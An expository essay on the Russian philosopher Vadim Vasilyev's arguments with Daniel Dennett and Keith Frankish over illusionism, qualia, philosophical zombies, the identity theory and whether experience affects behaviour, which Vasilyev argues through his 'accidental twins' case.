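# Vadim Vasilyev's disagreements with Daniel Dennett and illusionism about consciousness

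## The two positions and how the philosophers came to argue

Vadim Vasilyev (also spelled Vasiliev) is a historian of philosophy at Moscow State University. He holds that private experience is real, differs from anything physical and affects what people do. Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher at Tufts University, and Keith Frankish, a British-Greek philosopher, hold that consciousness is a matter of what the brain does, and that the further inner qualities people believe in are an illusion. Vasilyev questioned Dennett in two interviews, in 2010 and 2012, and debated both men in print in 2021.

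When someone drinks coffee, molecules bind to receptors in her mouth and nose, and signals travel to her brain. She recognises the drink, judges it weaker than yesterday's and reaches for the sugar. Neuroscientists can hope to explain each of these steps. But the coffee also tastes a certain way to her. Philosophers use the word qualia for felt qualities like this taste, the way red looks or the way pain feels. In the mid-1990s the Australian philosopher David Chalmers asked why and how brain activity comes with subjective experience at all, and he named this the hard problem of consciousness. What he called the "easy" problems concern what the brain does, such as telling coffee from tea or producing the words "this is bitter". Someone could apparently solve all of the easy problems and still not know why coffee tastes like anything to the person drinking it.

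Functionalists define a mental state by its causes, its effects and its links to other states. For them, tasting coffee is whatever state is normally caused by coffee on the tongue and leads the drinker to sip again, say "bitter" and compare this cup with the last one. A functionalist may add that the felt taste is real and is itself a functional property. Illusionists go further and hold that the drinker's experience only seems to have qualia, and that the task is to explain why it seems so.

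Dennett himself used a coffee example to make people doubt qualia. *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* (2024), a paper from Vasilyev's faculty, retells it in the first person. One morning the narrator no longer enjoys the usual coffee. Perhaps it tastes as it always did and the narrator's preferences have changed, or perhaps the preferences are the same and faulty senses now misrepresent the flavour. The narrator cannot tell which by attending to the taste, although people are supposed to know their qualia directly and infallibly. The example is a clearer objection to infallibility than to qualia, since someone who believes in qualia can admit to being a poor judge of how the coffee tasted yesterday and still insist that it tastes of something now.

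### Dennett's model of consciousness

Dennett developed his account in opposition to what he called the Cartesian Theater, an inner place where the brain's results come together and are displayed. He explained its appeal in an interview with Vasilyev and the philosopher Dmitry Volkov on 5 March 2010, which survives in English in the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies' *Интервью с Дэниелом К. Дэннетом* (2018) ("Interview with Daniel C. Dennett"). People suppose that one thing happens in the brain, then another, and that somewhere along the line the process crosses into a new medium, "and you have the glow of consciousness arriving". Dennett thought this was just wrong. A display needs a viewer, and an inner viewer would need another viewer inside him.

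In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett replaced the theatre with the Multiple Drafts model. Many processes work on the coffee in parallel, in different parts of the brain and at slightly different times. One registers heat, another bitterness, another the fact that the packet is new. They continually revise each other's results, and there is no point at which one draft becomes the official experience. Dennett admitted in 2010 that the book had offered no image vivid enough to compete with the theatre. He found one, "fame in the brain", soon after the book came out. Fame depends on how many other people take notice and what they do as a result, not on entering a special room. In the same way, Dennett said, consciousness is "a difference in influence, or a clout in the brain". When Vasilyev asked whether this was a second theory, Dennett replied that it was only a better metaphor for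 the first.

On Dennett's view, if the bitterness gains enough influence to steer what the drinker says, what she remembers at noon and whether she takes sugar, she is conscious of it, and nothing further has to happen to make it conscious. One can object that this describes what follows from an experience and leaves out the person having it. Dennett (2001) answered that theorists who trace these effects are analysing the conscious subject. He also saw his idea converging with the global neuronal workspace model, in which a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. By 2010 he was taking the competition for influence quite literally, treating single neurons as little agents with needs of their own. He said that the unity people feel in their experience was largely illusory and that, where it did exist, it was "an accomplishment, not a precondition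 for consciousness".

Dennett's account of colour also applies to the taste of coffee. He told his interviewers that an experience of green, like the word "green", is not itself green and merely stands for the colour. On his view, one colour experience differs from another in its links to memories, emotions and reactions. Someone who was once knocked down by a car of an odd yellow will think of the accident whenever he sees that yellow, and every colour has weaker associations of the same kind. Applied to coffee, the proposal is that once a theorist had explained how we recognise, like and remember it, nothing would be left over as "the taste", but Vasilyev thinks something would.

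### Frankish's illusionism

The name and the general formulation came later. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, began with an analogy. If some people seemed to move objects by thought alone, we could accept the power as real and revise physics to make room for it, accept it as real and look for an explanation in known forces such as electromagnetism, or conclude that it is a trick and find out how the trick works. Frankish applies the same three options to qualia, which he calls "phenomenal properties". Radical realists, who include dualists, take the first option, and conservative realists, who include most physicalists, take the second. Illusionists take the third, and so replace the hard problem with what Frankish calls the illusion problem of explaining why experiences seem to have qualia.

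He looks for the source of the illusion in introspection. The coffee drinker's sensory state has a complicated chemistry, carries information about the drink, and sets off emotions and urges. Introspection gives her access to only part of this and presents the whole as one simple feel. Frankish calls the physical property that typically triggers such a misrepresentation "quasi-phenomenal". The property itself is not bitter or "feely". The introspective representation must not have a feel either, or the theory would be explaining qualia with more qualia.

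Frankish separates this view from a weaker and more popular one, which holds that the taste is real but that people are wrong to think it private, ineffable or beyond the reach of physics. He doubts that the weaker view is stable. Without privacy and ineffability, it is hard to say what is left of the taste except a property that makes people judge that there is a taste. Anyone who finds this convincing has to choose between illusionism and radical realism. Much of the dispute with Vasilyev makes most sense as one between people who have already rejected the weaker view.

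Illusionists rely mainly on two arguments. The first, a debunking argument, holds that if people's belief in something, such as UFOs, can be fully explained by causes unconnected with it, the belief is no evidence that it exists. Even many opponents of physicalism accept that non-physical qualia are not needed to explain why people believe in qualia and talk about them. That belief would then be no evidence for qualia. Vasilyev's theory bears directly on this argument because he denies that brain processes alone can account for behaviour. The second argument is that qualia are odd, since they resist physical explanation and each person can detect only their own. The simplest explanation of such a thing is generally that it is an illusion, provided error is possible. Frankish argues that error is possible here because nobody can check introspection from the inside.

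Critics say this throws away the data. In *Could Consciousness be an Illusion?* (2014), Philip Goff, a panpsychist (someone who thinks consciousness is a basic feature of matter), wrote that he was more certain of the pain in his knee than of the external world. He also argued that thoughts are a kind of conscious experience, so merely believing that one is conscious would make the belief true. He conceded that the premise about thoughts is highly contentious, and an illusionist who gives a functional account of belief will reject it. Frankish replied in *Not Disillusioned* (2016) that the thing to be explained is what people call conscious experience, and that whether it involves qualia or only an illusion of them is the point in dispute. This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it does not explain how the illusion arises, and Frankish admitted that illusionists could so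 far offer only vague sketches of that.

Dennett accepted the label of illusionism, though he disliked what people made of it. As early as 1993, in a passage that The New York Review of Books later printed, he called the idea of phenomenal properties over and above functional ones "a multi-faceted illusion, an artifact of bad theorizing". Yet he complained of readers who reduced his theory to "consciousness is an illusion", asked whose illusion it was supposed to be, and dismissed it as self-refuting. His contribution to the 2016 journal issue on Frankish's paper was titled "Illusionism as the Obvious Default Theory of Consciousness". Frankish replied that he could not agree more and had put the case less robustly only for tactical reasons. They differed only on procedure. Dennett warned against drawing up a fixed list of theoretical options before doing the detailed empirical work, and Frankish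 accepted the point. Gorbachev (2024), in *Иллюзионистская теория сознания как развитие теории тождества ментального и физического* ("The illusionist theory of consciousness as a development of the identity theory of the mental and the physical"), sensibly credits Dennett with inspiring the theory and Frankish with formulating it. Both men say that consciousness exists but deny that it has qualia.

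### Vasilyev and the armchair

Vasilyev came to the subject from the history of philosophy. He has written books on Kant's metaphysics, eighteenth-century psychology and David Hume. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* (2009), he took up Chalmers's question, criticised the answers of Dennett, John Searle and Chalmers, and proposed his own, which was meant to respect common-sense intuitions. He developed it in *Consciousness and Things* (2014), which has no published English translation. The fullest account in English is *Vasiliev's 'Consciousness and Things'* (Beavitt, 2023).

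Beavitt reports that Vasilyev openly practises "armchair philosophy" and opposes the tendency to turn philosophy into an assistant to empirical science. Vasilyev starts from a few beliefs that he thinks nobody can help having, such as that nothing happens without a cause and that things do not vanish when people stop perceiving them. Hume had shown that no one can prove the causal belief, either by pure reasoning or from experience, and Vasilyev does not try. He works out by argument what the belief commits people to when they combine it with their other natural beliefs, whereas a phenomenologist such as Edmund Husserl would rely mainly on description. The result is a picture of the world "in which we cannot but believe", and Vasilyev does not claim to know how things are in themselves.

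Dennett had little patience with armchair philosophy and told Vasilyev so in 2010. When Dennett named Hume as the first philosopher he would invite to dinner in heaven, Vasilyev pointed out that Hume was an armchair philosopher. Dennett answered that those were early days and that Hume believed he had found a sort of experimental method. Today, he said, someone who knows only philosophy works in air that is too thin, and should also learn some neuroscience, history, mathematics or art. He saw a very limited role for the pure armchair metaphysician and said that "almost nothing that is done in that tradition is worth doing".

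Dennett's remark is less sweeping than it sounds. In the same conversation he defended the philosopher's training in argument, and he readily used thought experiments. He admitted that the one time he used questionnaires, for a book on religion, they produced nothing publishable. He claimed that his theory of consciousness is subject to experimental tests, and that in twenty years no result had seriously challenged its basic idea. This gives the theory modest support, because a believer in qualia can usually accept the same experiments.

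Dennett and Vasilyev disagree about where a theory of consciousness should start, as well as about the role of experiments. Dennett thought a theorist should first explain how brain states can be about anything, and then use that account to explain consciousness. Vasilyev agrees that a purely physical or behavioural account of beliefs and desires is possible, but thinks this makes them a poor place to start. He starts with the image a person has when imagining an orange, which he thinks resists such an account. Vasilyev and the illusionists also disagree about how far to trust a belief that people cannot help holding. Frankish grants that people have a powerful intuition that qualia are real, but recommends not trusting it, at least while neuroscience is so rudimentary. Vasilyev's method is to work out what follows from natural beliefs, whatever the conclusion. An illusionist could accept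 every step of such an argument as a description of how people must think, and still ask whether the world is that way.

### From Moscow to Greenland and into print

Most of these meetings took place at the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies, a research unit of Moscow State University's philosophy department that Vasilyev co-directs. Dennett probably gave the 2010 interview remotely, since he ended it by looking forward to "seeing you in person and shaking your hands". He came to Moscow two years later. The center's *Consciousness Explained. Interview with Daniel Dennett* (2018) records that Vasilyev and Volkov interviewed him again on 21 June 2012. Dennett also lectured on Hume at the university that day.

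In June 2014 the Center took about thirty academics and graduate students to Greenland for a week aboard a schooner, the *Rembrandt van Rijn*. Volkov, an internet entrepreneur as well as a philosopher, paid for it. Dennett, Frankish and Chalmers all went. Vasilyev does not appear in the list of participants in the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies' *Conferences and the round table discussions*, and it seems that he stayed behind. The speakers presented one another's theories instead of their own, after which the person under discussion could correct the account and answer criticism. The cognitive scientist Andy Clark, for instance, presented Dennett's ideas. Illusionism was the majority view on board, by Goff's account, with himself, Chalmers and the dualist Martine Nida-Rümelin as the official opposition. Goff found in long talks with Frankish that they agreed on one large point: no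 conventional neuroscientific theory will explain why the brain has an inner life. Goff concluded that science must go beyond such theories, and Frankish that there is no inner life of that kind to explain. (Goff also wrote "A way forward to solve the hard problem of consciousness", a letter that the Center's website lists among Vasilyev's articles.)

Vasilyev put his case to the illusionists Dennett and Frankish in 2021, in a printed discussion of his argument that two physically identical brains could have different experiences. Both replied, as did Eric Olson, Daniel Stoljar and Colin McGinn, and Vasilyev answered them. He returned to Dennett's philosophy in an essay in 2024, the year Dennett died.

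## Mental images and zombies

To explain what he means by consciousness, Vasilyev asks the reader to imagine an orange. In *Consciousness and Things* he takes the image present to her as his model of consciousness. In Beavitt's translation he calls the imaginary orange "a given", which is roughly something a person finds in her experience before she has any theory about it. It counts as mental because only one person can have it. Several people can look at the same orange on a table, and a surgeon can look at the imaginer's brain, but nobody else has her imagined orange.

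Vasilyev prefers an image to a belief or a desire because he thinks that beliefs and desires can be read in purely physical or behavioural terms. Wanting an orange would then be a readiness to go to the fruit bowl, or to the shop if the bowl is empty. This concedes a great deal to Dennett, whose "intentional stance" is the practice of predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires, and works on a chess computer as well as on a person. But in a note to his English article *"The Hard Problem of Consciousness" and Two Arguments for Interactionism*, Vasilyev (2009) adds that desires also have a qualitative side, even though they can be read as dispositions to behave. An image is a cleaner case because someone on a bus can picture an orange and do nothing about it.

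### The 2010 interview

Vasilyev pressed Dennett on mental images in the 2010 interview, though he probably meant some of his questions to draw Dennett out rather than to state his own view. In the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies' transcript, he begins by reminding Dennett of his earlier claim that people are zombies and asking whether we really are.

A philosophical zombie is an imagined being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experience. Dennett called the whole idea "a manifest failure of imagination" instead of answering yes or no. He said the zombies of Haitian folklore are easy to spot because they sleepwalk and do not laugh at jokes, whereas the philosophers' zombie laughs in all the right places. He then described a cat that is atom for atom like a real one. It purrs, laps milk, stretches in the sun and has cat DNA in all its cells, but it is not alive.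 Dennett could not see what anyone would mean by that. He said philosophers who took zombies seriously should also complain that biology had not yet tackled "the hard problem of life".

He was comparing believers in zombies with vitalists, who held that living things contain a special life force. The cat is absurd because being alive consists in doing things such as growing, feeding and repairing damage, and this cat does all of them. Dennett and believers in qualia disagree about whether being conscious also consists in doing things, so the analogy assumes Dennett's answer. It is still a useful warning, because a vitalist would have sincerely but wrongly said that he could conceive of the lifeless cat.

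Vasilyev next argued that since he could imagine Dennett without any mental images, he could imagine that Dennett was a zombie. This inference is hasty, because a person without images may still feel pain and taste food. Dennett instead replied that he could easily imagine Vasilyev deaf, blind or without imagery, and that some people do report having no imagery, but such people can say what they lack. A zombie, he said, would not think anything was wrong, and would fondly recall yesterday's chocolate cake and the truffles on its omelette the day before. Dennett said he had tried and failed to conceive of someone who was as attentive to his own sensations as Vasilyev seemed to be but had no consciousness.

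Dennett is right that taking away someone's images does not make him a zombie if he then reports that they are gone. But Dennett also said that the zombie *has* a rich mental life and *loves* to remember the cake, whereas a believer in qualia would allow only that it talks and acts as if it did. Vasilyev's concession about beliefs and desires lets him accept more of Dennett's description. His zombie could believe that it ate cake, want more of it, and even believe that it was picturing the cake, and would lack only the picture. Dennett would ask what the picture could add, and at this stage each man was mostly reporting what he could or could not conceive.

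Vasilyev asked Dennett, "But you don't see my mental images, do you?" Dennett admitted that he did not, and asked Vasilyev to imagine a capital D, turn it ninety degrees anticlockwise, bring a capital J up underneath and attach it to the middle. When Dennett asked what he saw, Vasilyev answered, "An umbrella?!" Dennett said the answer proved that Vasilyev had mental imagery, and Vasilyev called it a very good proof.

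The umbrella task is good proof of an ability, but it leaves open whether Vasilyev had an image in his own sense of the word. Someone might also reach the answer by reasoning that a D is a straight line closed by a curve, that after the turn the curve is on top, and that a dome on a hooked stick is an umbrella. A fairly simple drawing program could do the same, and a zombie would by definition say "umbrella" too. Dennett would not have seen this as a gap, because for him having imagery is having a "capacity to engage with mental imagery", which people reveal in many ways and which psychologists such as Stephen Kosslyn and Roger Shepard have studied in experiments. Vasilyev already believed that he had images, so his praise for the proof is hardly a concession, and he went straight on to ask what images are.

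Dennett said that mental images are not pictures in the brain. Imagining is like seeing, which does not involve such pictures either. The last real picture in seeing is the one on the retina, which is upside down and in colour. Beyond the optic nerve, the brain forms several dozen maps that preserve the layout of the retinal image, and some of them become active when a person imagines something. With the right dyes, an experimenter could make the pattern visible. But the processes that work on a map may not use its layout. Dennett thought that to find out how far something is like a picture, one has to ask what information the brain can extract from it, for instance whether point B lies between A and C. He proposed giving up everyday words like "image" and thinking instead about "data structures and their powers".

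In his example, he tells his students to close their eyes and imagine a purple cow, then asks whether it is facing left or right. Some realise they cannot say. Most have not imagined an udder either, though they add one as soon as he mentions it. A painter has to decide which way a cow faces, so what these students imagined was not much like a painting.

Dennett's cow example is good evidence against a finished picture in the head, but Vasilyev's image of an orange does not have to be a finished picture. A vague image can be just as private as a sharp one. The example is a bigger problem for Vasilyev's use of the word "given", because the students seem to invent the udder when Dennett asks about it, and something given ought to be already there for them to find. Dennett can easily explain why the students have trouble answering, since a student who never settled which way the cow faced has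 no such information to extract. He does not explain why they have anything before the mind's eye while they answer. Vasilyev would insist that this is a further question, which Dennett would deny.

They had a similar exchange about dreams. Volkov, the other interviewer, had asked about colours, and Dennett had said that they are properties of surfaces in the world that produce certain effects in creatures with colour vision. Vasilyev then asked about the colours he sees in his dreams. The question tests Dennett's view because the dreamer has no coloured surface in front of him, so any red in the dream seemingly must be in the mind. Dennett answered that there is none. Someone who dreams of eating a horse has not eaten one, and someone who dreams of a red, white and blue car has only dreamed that he saw one. "I do not think that is going to satisfy you," he added. He then compared dreams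 with novels. If a novelist gives her heroine bright red hair, he said, there is no deeper fact about how red it is.

The example of the horse doesn't help much, because nobody thinks the horse is real. The novel is more helpful because it shows how a dream could be about something red without containing anything red. But reading about red hair is very different from dreaming of seeing it, and a believer in qualia wants to know what the difference is. Given what Dennett said about colour elsewhere in the interview, he would look for the difference in the emotions and memories that each experience evokes. Vasilyev said only "Very interesting" and changed the subject.

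### Vasilyev's kettle

He gave his own answer about zombies fourteen years later. The collection *zombies* (Anokhin, Besedin and colleagues, 2024), made up of short essays by twenty researchers, marked the tenth anniversary of *Consciousness and Things*. The editors asked the contributors whether zombies are conceivable, whether they are therefore possible, and what their possibility would mean for materialism. A zombie here duplicates a person physically as well as behaviourally.

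Vasilyev starts with an electric kettle, which most people can easily conceive of as having no experiences. He then asks the reader to imagine gradually changing its shape, its material and the mobility of its parts until it looks and works exactly like an ordinary human being. He says the reader will not find a reason at any stage to say that she can no longer conceive of it without experiences. He concludes that there are no grounds for denying that zombies are conceivable.

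The philosopher Daniel Stoljar has argued that we do not know all the relevant facts about how the body works, and that some of the unknown facts might be impossible to conceive of without experience. Vasilyev compares this possibility to Bertrand Russell's china teapot in orbit between Earth and Mars, which is hard to disprove but nobody has reason to believe in. The known facts about the body can all be conceived of without experience, and anyone who expects the unknown ones to be radically different should say why.

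Dennett's cat example raises a problem for the kettle argument. Suppose the reader imagines turning the kettle, by small changes, into a cat instead of a person. She may never reach a stage at which she has to say that it is now alive, yet the finished cat, which is atom for atom like a real one, is alive. So the lack of an obvious turning point does not show that the finished person could lack experience. Vasilyev could reply that life is built up out of functions and experience is not, but functionalists would deny this, and the kettle argument gives them no new reason to accept it.

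Vasilyev also holds that whatever is clearly conceivable is possible. Konstantin Frolov, another contributor, rejects this. He does not know the first trillion digits of pi, but he can imagine a better-informed person telling him that there is a row of nines at a certain place. If the digits there are different, he has imagined something impossible. Vasilyev could say that Frolov did not conceive of the digits clearly enough, but then someone who conceives of a zombie without knowing much about the brain might not be conceiving of it clearly enough either.

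Vasilyev claims only that zombies are logically possible. He denies that they are really possible, meaning possible under the laws of our world. If they were, a person's experiences could vanish without any change in his behaviour, and Vasilyev's "zombie heir" would still reach for the kettle every morning. Unless brain and experience can each be enough to cause the same action, this would make epiphenomenalism true, the view that the brain causes experiences but experiences have no effect on the brain or on behaviour. Vasilyev thinks that epiphenomenalism is very probably false. He and Dennett therefore agree that there are no zombies around us, but for different reasons. Dennett thinks that anything that does everything a conscious person does is conscious, while Vasilyev thinks that, in our world, a being with no experiences could not do everything a conscious person does.

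### The two clocks

Vasilyev acknowledges that zombies alone cannot refute materialism, because he claims only that they are logically possible. A materialist can reply that experiences and brain processes are the same things under two descriptions, and that they seem separable only because people know them in different ways. This is the identity theory, which Ullin Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart put forward in the 1950s. Vasilyev accepts several objections to it, including Saul Kripke's and Chalmers's, and adds one of his own.

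Vasilyev asks what anyone could observe if the identity theory were true. A scientist who found a certain brain process whenever someone imagined an orange, and never otherwise, would have verified a correlation. Most identity theorists claim more, so their theory ought to have a further observable consequence. The identity of the Morning Star and the Evening Star does have one, because an astronomer who kept the Evening Star in view would eventually see it take the place of the Morning Star. Vasilyev can think of no comparable way to follow a brain process until it turns out to be an imagined orange. In the 2009 article, he concludes that the identity theory should be rejected because no one can verify it. In *Consciousness and Things*, he argues that a claim of this kind is either meaningless or false, and that since this one seems meaningful, it is false.

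Identity theorists usually say they are inferring the best explanation. If an experience and a brain process always occur together, the simplest account is that they are the same thing. Vasilyev answers with the example of two clocks, built differently and in different parts of the world, that keep exactly the same time for no known reason. Nobody would explain this by saying that they are one clock. He thinks an inference to the best explanation makes sense only when there is some way to verify its conclusion.

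The clocks are not a very close parallel. We know that there are two of them because they are in different places and have different parts, whereas nobody has observed an imagined orange in one place and the matching brain process in another. An identity theorist can also ask Vasilyev what further observation would confirm that the image is distinct from the brain process if it always accompanies it. If there is none, his test counts against distinctness as much as identity, and the two claims cannot both be false. To decide between them, Vasilyev needs a case in which experience and the brain do not vary together, and he looks for one in his argument from people's different histories.

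Verification tests in general also face a well-known objection. If a statement is verifiable only when it follows from a finite set of observations, then "every event has a cause" fails the test, and so do the laws of nature, which the test's supporters wanted to protect. Weakening the test, so that a statement only has to make some difference to what we expect to observe, allows any statement to pass. Vasilyev accepts that the strict test does not work for general or abstract statements. But he regards the identity of an experience with a brain process as a factual claim, and says that nobody has shown the test to fail for such claims. In the 2024 essay he denies that Karl Popper and Alonzo Church discredited the test.

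This restriction is reasonable, although the full identity theory is general, since it covers every experience of every person. Vasilyev would have to apply his test to single cases, such as this image and this brain process. He also points out a weakness in his own argument. He infers that there is no way to verify the identity from the fact that we cannot conceive of one, but earlier in the essay he rejects inferences of this form. For example, a man who has never seen violet may be unable to conceive of any colour besides those he knows, but someone can show him that another exists by showing him a violet kettle. Vasilyev thinks such inferences usually give plausible results in particular cases, so he claims only that materialism is very probably false.

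### Whether the argument reaches an illusionist

Even if the argument works, it works only against people who believe in qualia and identify them with something in the brain, and illusionists don't believe in qualia. Artem Besedin, answering the questions about zombies from an illusionist point of view, said that we *are* zombies and so have no difficulty conceiving of them. This sounds like the opposite of what Dennett said in 2010 because the two mean different things by "zombie". Besedin's zombie lacks only qualia, which he thinks everyone lacks, while Dennett's would have to lack consciousness but keep every capacity that Dennett thinks makes up consciousness.

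Illusionists still make some identity claims. Gorbachev, who presents illusionism as a development of the identity theory, says that people have subjective experiences and that these are brain processes which introspection distorts. Dennett said that mental images are data structures. Vasilyev might ask how anyone could verify these claims. But an illusionist describes an image by what it does, such as enabling someone to answer "umbrella", and a scientist can look for whatever in the brain does that job. The scientist could then interfere with it and see whether the answers change. Such a test would not satisfy Vasilyev, because by an image he means what is present to the person, whatever answers she gives. He would first have to persuade the illusionist that there is such a thing, and for that he relies on the claim that it is given. Dennett later questioned whether the first-person point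 of view is a secure place to start.

Zombies may even help the illusionist. Taras Tarasenko, one of Anokhin's co-authors, points out that a zombie would wrongly believe that it had qualia, and that the correct explanation of its belief would not mention qualia. The debunking argument needs just this kind of explanation. Tarasenko thinks believers in qualia have a reply if the argument relies only on a logically possible, purely physical world where beings like us believe that they have qualia. Believers in qualia might have some kind of knowledge that our world is different. But he thinks this reply is unavailable to anyone who accepts that zombies, who are our exact physical duplicates, are possible. Vasilyev accepts that zombies are logically possible, but he thinks that in our world people would not behave as they do without experience. Neither the kettle nor the clocks can establish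 that, so he needs a separate argument that experience affects behaviour.

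## Vasilyev's argument that experience makes a difference to behaviour

When a thirsty woman reaches for a glass of water, most people would say she does it because she feels thirsty. Epiphenomenalists say that a process in her brain causes both the movement and the thirst, and that the thirst itself has no effect. Vasilyev wants to show that they are wrong without giving up causal closure. *Grounding Causal Closure*, following the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, defines this as the principle that if a physical event has a cause at a certain time, it has a physical cause at that time. In the woman's case, nerves fire and make her muscles contract, which moves her arm. This seems to leave no role for her thirst, so Vasilyev's task looks hopeless.

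His way out depends on how closely experience follows the physical facts. According to local supervenience, the laws of nature guarantee that two physically identical brains have the same experiences. An atom-for-atom copy of the thirsty woman's brain would feel the same thirst. According to global supervenience, the laws of nature guarantee that two physically identical worlds contain the same experiences. This thesis is weaker, because it allows the thirst to depend partly on something outside the brain. Dmitry Volkov, who interviewed Dennett together with Vasilyev, illustrates the difference with a painting. A perfect copy of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* would be as beautiful as the original but worth far less, because Munch did not paint it. The original's value therefore depends on more than its paint and canvas. But if someone duplicated the whole world, including Munch and his history,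 the duplicate world's *Scream* would be worth as much there as the original is here.

Vasilyev thinks experience resembles value in this respect, which puts him in a small minority. As he points out in *Discussion. Local Natural Supervenience and Causation* (Vasilyev, Olson and colleagues, 2021), Chalmers, Searle and Colin McGinn all accept local supervenience for experience, and philosophers seldom explain in detail why they believe it.

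### The argument from other minds

In the 2009 article, Vasilyev first rejects three familiar arguments against epiphenomenalism. One is that people who feel thirsty tend to drink, but an epiphenomenalist accepts this correlation and denies only that the thirst causes the drinking. Some philosophers argue that consciousness could not have evolved if it had no effects. Vasilyev answers that a mutation that produces a useful trait may also produce a neutral one, and consciousness could be the neutral one. Others argue that if experiences had no effects, nobody could know about them, since what people say about their experiences would not depend on having any. Vasilyev allows the epiphenomenalist to reply that people may know their experiences immediately, without being affected by them. This is generous of him, because the illusionists' debunking argument relies on the same gap between qualia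 and what people say about them.

The first of Vasilyev's own arguments starts from the belief that other people have minds. A woman who burns her hand and cries out knows that she feels pain. When she sees a man burn his hand and cry out, she infers that he feels pain too. But if pain does not cause the cry, Vasilyev argues, the man would still cry out without it, and she has no reason to think he feels anything. An epiphenomenalist can answer that the same brain process produces both the cry and the pain. Vasilyev asks how the woman could know this without doing neuroscience. She would have to appeal to simplicity, and say that a world where people who behave alike also feel alike is more uniform than one where she alone feels anything.

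Vasilyev replies that the world with one conscious person is simpler. Other people's feelings would do nothing, so believing in them would multiply entities without necessity. At best the woman could adopt Dennett's intentional stance towards other people, as she might towards a chess computer. The epiphenomenalist therefore has to treat everyone else as a zombie, which contradicts common sense.

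Whether this argument works depends on how one measures simplicity. Vasilyev's world with only one conscious person contains fewer feelings, but it may need more complicated laws, since the same brain process would produce pain in that person and nothing in anyone else. Even if he is right about simplicity, he has shown only that an epiphenomenalist has no good reason to believe in other minds, and epiphenomenalism could still be true. This matters less for Vasilyev's purposes, because he is asking what people can consistently believe, given the beliefs they cannot help having.

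### The same brain with a different past

The main argument, which Vasilyev regards as new and hopes is conclusive, has three premises:

1. Events that are exactly alike can have different causes.
2. People's memories generally reflect what actually happened to them.
3. People's behaviour generally matches their experiences, including what they want.

He thinks each of these is almost a truism. Someone can break a cup in the same way with her left hand or her right, and different factors can cause the same rise in the stock market. Memory is often incomplete or mistaken, but people with different pasts tend to remember different things. And even an epiphenomenalist admits that a person who wants water usually picks up the water rather than the wine.

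Vasilyev then applies the premise about causes to the brain. The state of a brain at a given moment is a huge collection of events, and at least some of them could have come about in other ways. So the laws of nature allow two people with different pasts to arrive at exactly the same physical state. He calls such people "accidental twins".

Suppose Vera spent her childhood summers with a grandmother who squeezed oranges every morning, while Nina spent hers at her father's kiosk, drinking Coke. At noon today, by an enormous coincidence, their brains and bodies are in exactly the same state and they are sitting in identical cafés. Since memories generally reflect the past, Vera remembers the oranges and Nina remembers the kiosk. These memories affect what they want. When a waiter offers each of them juice or Coke, Vera wants and takes the juice, while Nina wants and takes the Coke. Nothing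 in their bodies or in the cafés can explain why they chose differently, so the explanation must lie in their experiences. Experience therefore makes a difference to behaviour, and local supervenience is false.

An epiphenomenalist might accept that Vera and Nina have different memories but insist that they will still order the same drink. In the 2021 discussion, Vasilyev responds by asking the reader to imagine trillions of such twins, all reaching for the juice despite having different memories and desires. Most of them would be taking a drink they did not want. Yet in the people we know, desires and behaviour do match, and we are no more natural than the twins are, so this match would be something like a miracle. This is a good reply to an epiphenomenalist who grants that the twins' memories differ. Most epiphenomenalists would not grant it, because they think that the brain produces experience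 and that the same brain would produce the same experience.

Much therefore depends on whether Vera and Nina could be physically identical and still remember different things. The premises about memory and behaviour hold only as a rule, and some of Vasilyev's colleagues suggested that accidental twins might be among the exceptions. Vasilyev replied that this also needs proof and that he saw no clear way to prove it. But his own argument depends on the rule holding in a case that nobody has ever observed. An objection that came up again in 2021 is that people remember their pasts because events leave traces in their brains. If so, one would expect the rule to fail for two people with the same traces.

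A critic could also challenge the premise about causes by arguing that a completely specific event has only one possible cause. A ball can bounce off the floor for many reasons, for example, but there are fewer ways for it to bounce exactly two metres. Vasilyev partly agrees. He thinks a completely specific description would have to include the state of the whole world at that moment, and he limits the premise to local events, such as those in a single brain.

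If the argument works, it also gives Vasilyev the example his case against the identity theory lacked, in which experience and the brain vary separately. He may seem to have assumed this from the start, since memories that *are* brain states could not differ between identical brains. Vasilyev compares his reasoning to that of someone who sees a plump man enter a building every morning and a slim man leave soon afterwards. She concludes that they are two people who work in shifts, and she has not assumed her conclusion just because it might be one man in disguise. The comparison is logically fair, but she has seen both men's shapes for herself, while nobody has observed two identical brains with different memories.

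### Objections from colleagues

Vasilyev answers two other objections in the 2009 article. One draws on Hilary Putnam's argument that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on her surroundings. Suppose that one girl grows up beside a lake of water and another beside a lake of some other liquid that looks and tastes the same. They have different pasts, but their memories of swimming could feel exactly alike. Vasilyev agrees that this is possible but says it does not matter, because he needs only some cases in which people could notice the difference between two pasts, as they could with the oranges and the kiosk.

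The British philosopher Richard Swinburne worried that if Vera's craving for juice depends on her childhood as well as on her present brain, her childhood seems to act on her directly across the years. Vasilyev replies that one thing can depend on another logically without being its effect. This is true, but it does not help much here. Whether a recollection of a grandmother's kitchen is a genuine memory depends logically on whether the kitchen existed, but how the recollection feels does not. His better reply is that he denies only local supervenience. Something in the physical world today, outside Vera's brain, may distinguish her situation from Nina's, in which case her childhood does not have to act on her from the past.

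He adds that philosophers have no better reason to believe "same brain, same qualia" than the reverse principle, "same qualia, same brain", which everyone has denied since the rise of functionalism. But functionalists have a reason to treat the two principles differently, because devices built from different parts can do the same job, as spring-driven and electric clocks do, whereas devices with exactly the same parts in the same state would normally do the same thing.

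### Volkov's hard disk

Volkov published the most detailed criticism in 2015. He argued that if Vasilyev's reasoning disproves local supervenience, it probably disproves global supervenience too. The present state of the world is also a collection of events, which could have had different causes. There could then be a world physically identical to ours in which people remembered different things, and experience would not depend on the physical at all.

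Vasilyev would reply that the state of the whole world, unlike the state of one brain, can have only one cause. Volkov was not convinced. He imagined the Sahara covered with billiard tables, on each of which a player could pot the ball off either the left or the right cushion. If all the balls are now in the pockets, this could have happened in far more ways than with a single table. But the example considers only the balls. Each shot also disturbs the air and marks the cloth, so a complete description of the desert might rule out every history but one. Whether it would depends on the laws of physics, and Vasilyev's appeal to natural beliefs cannot easily settle that question.

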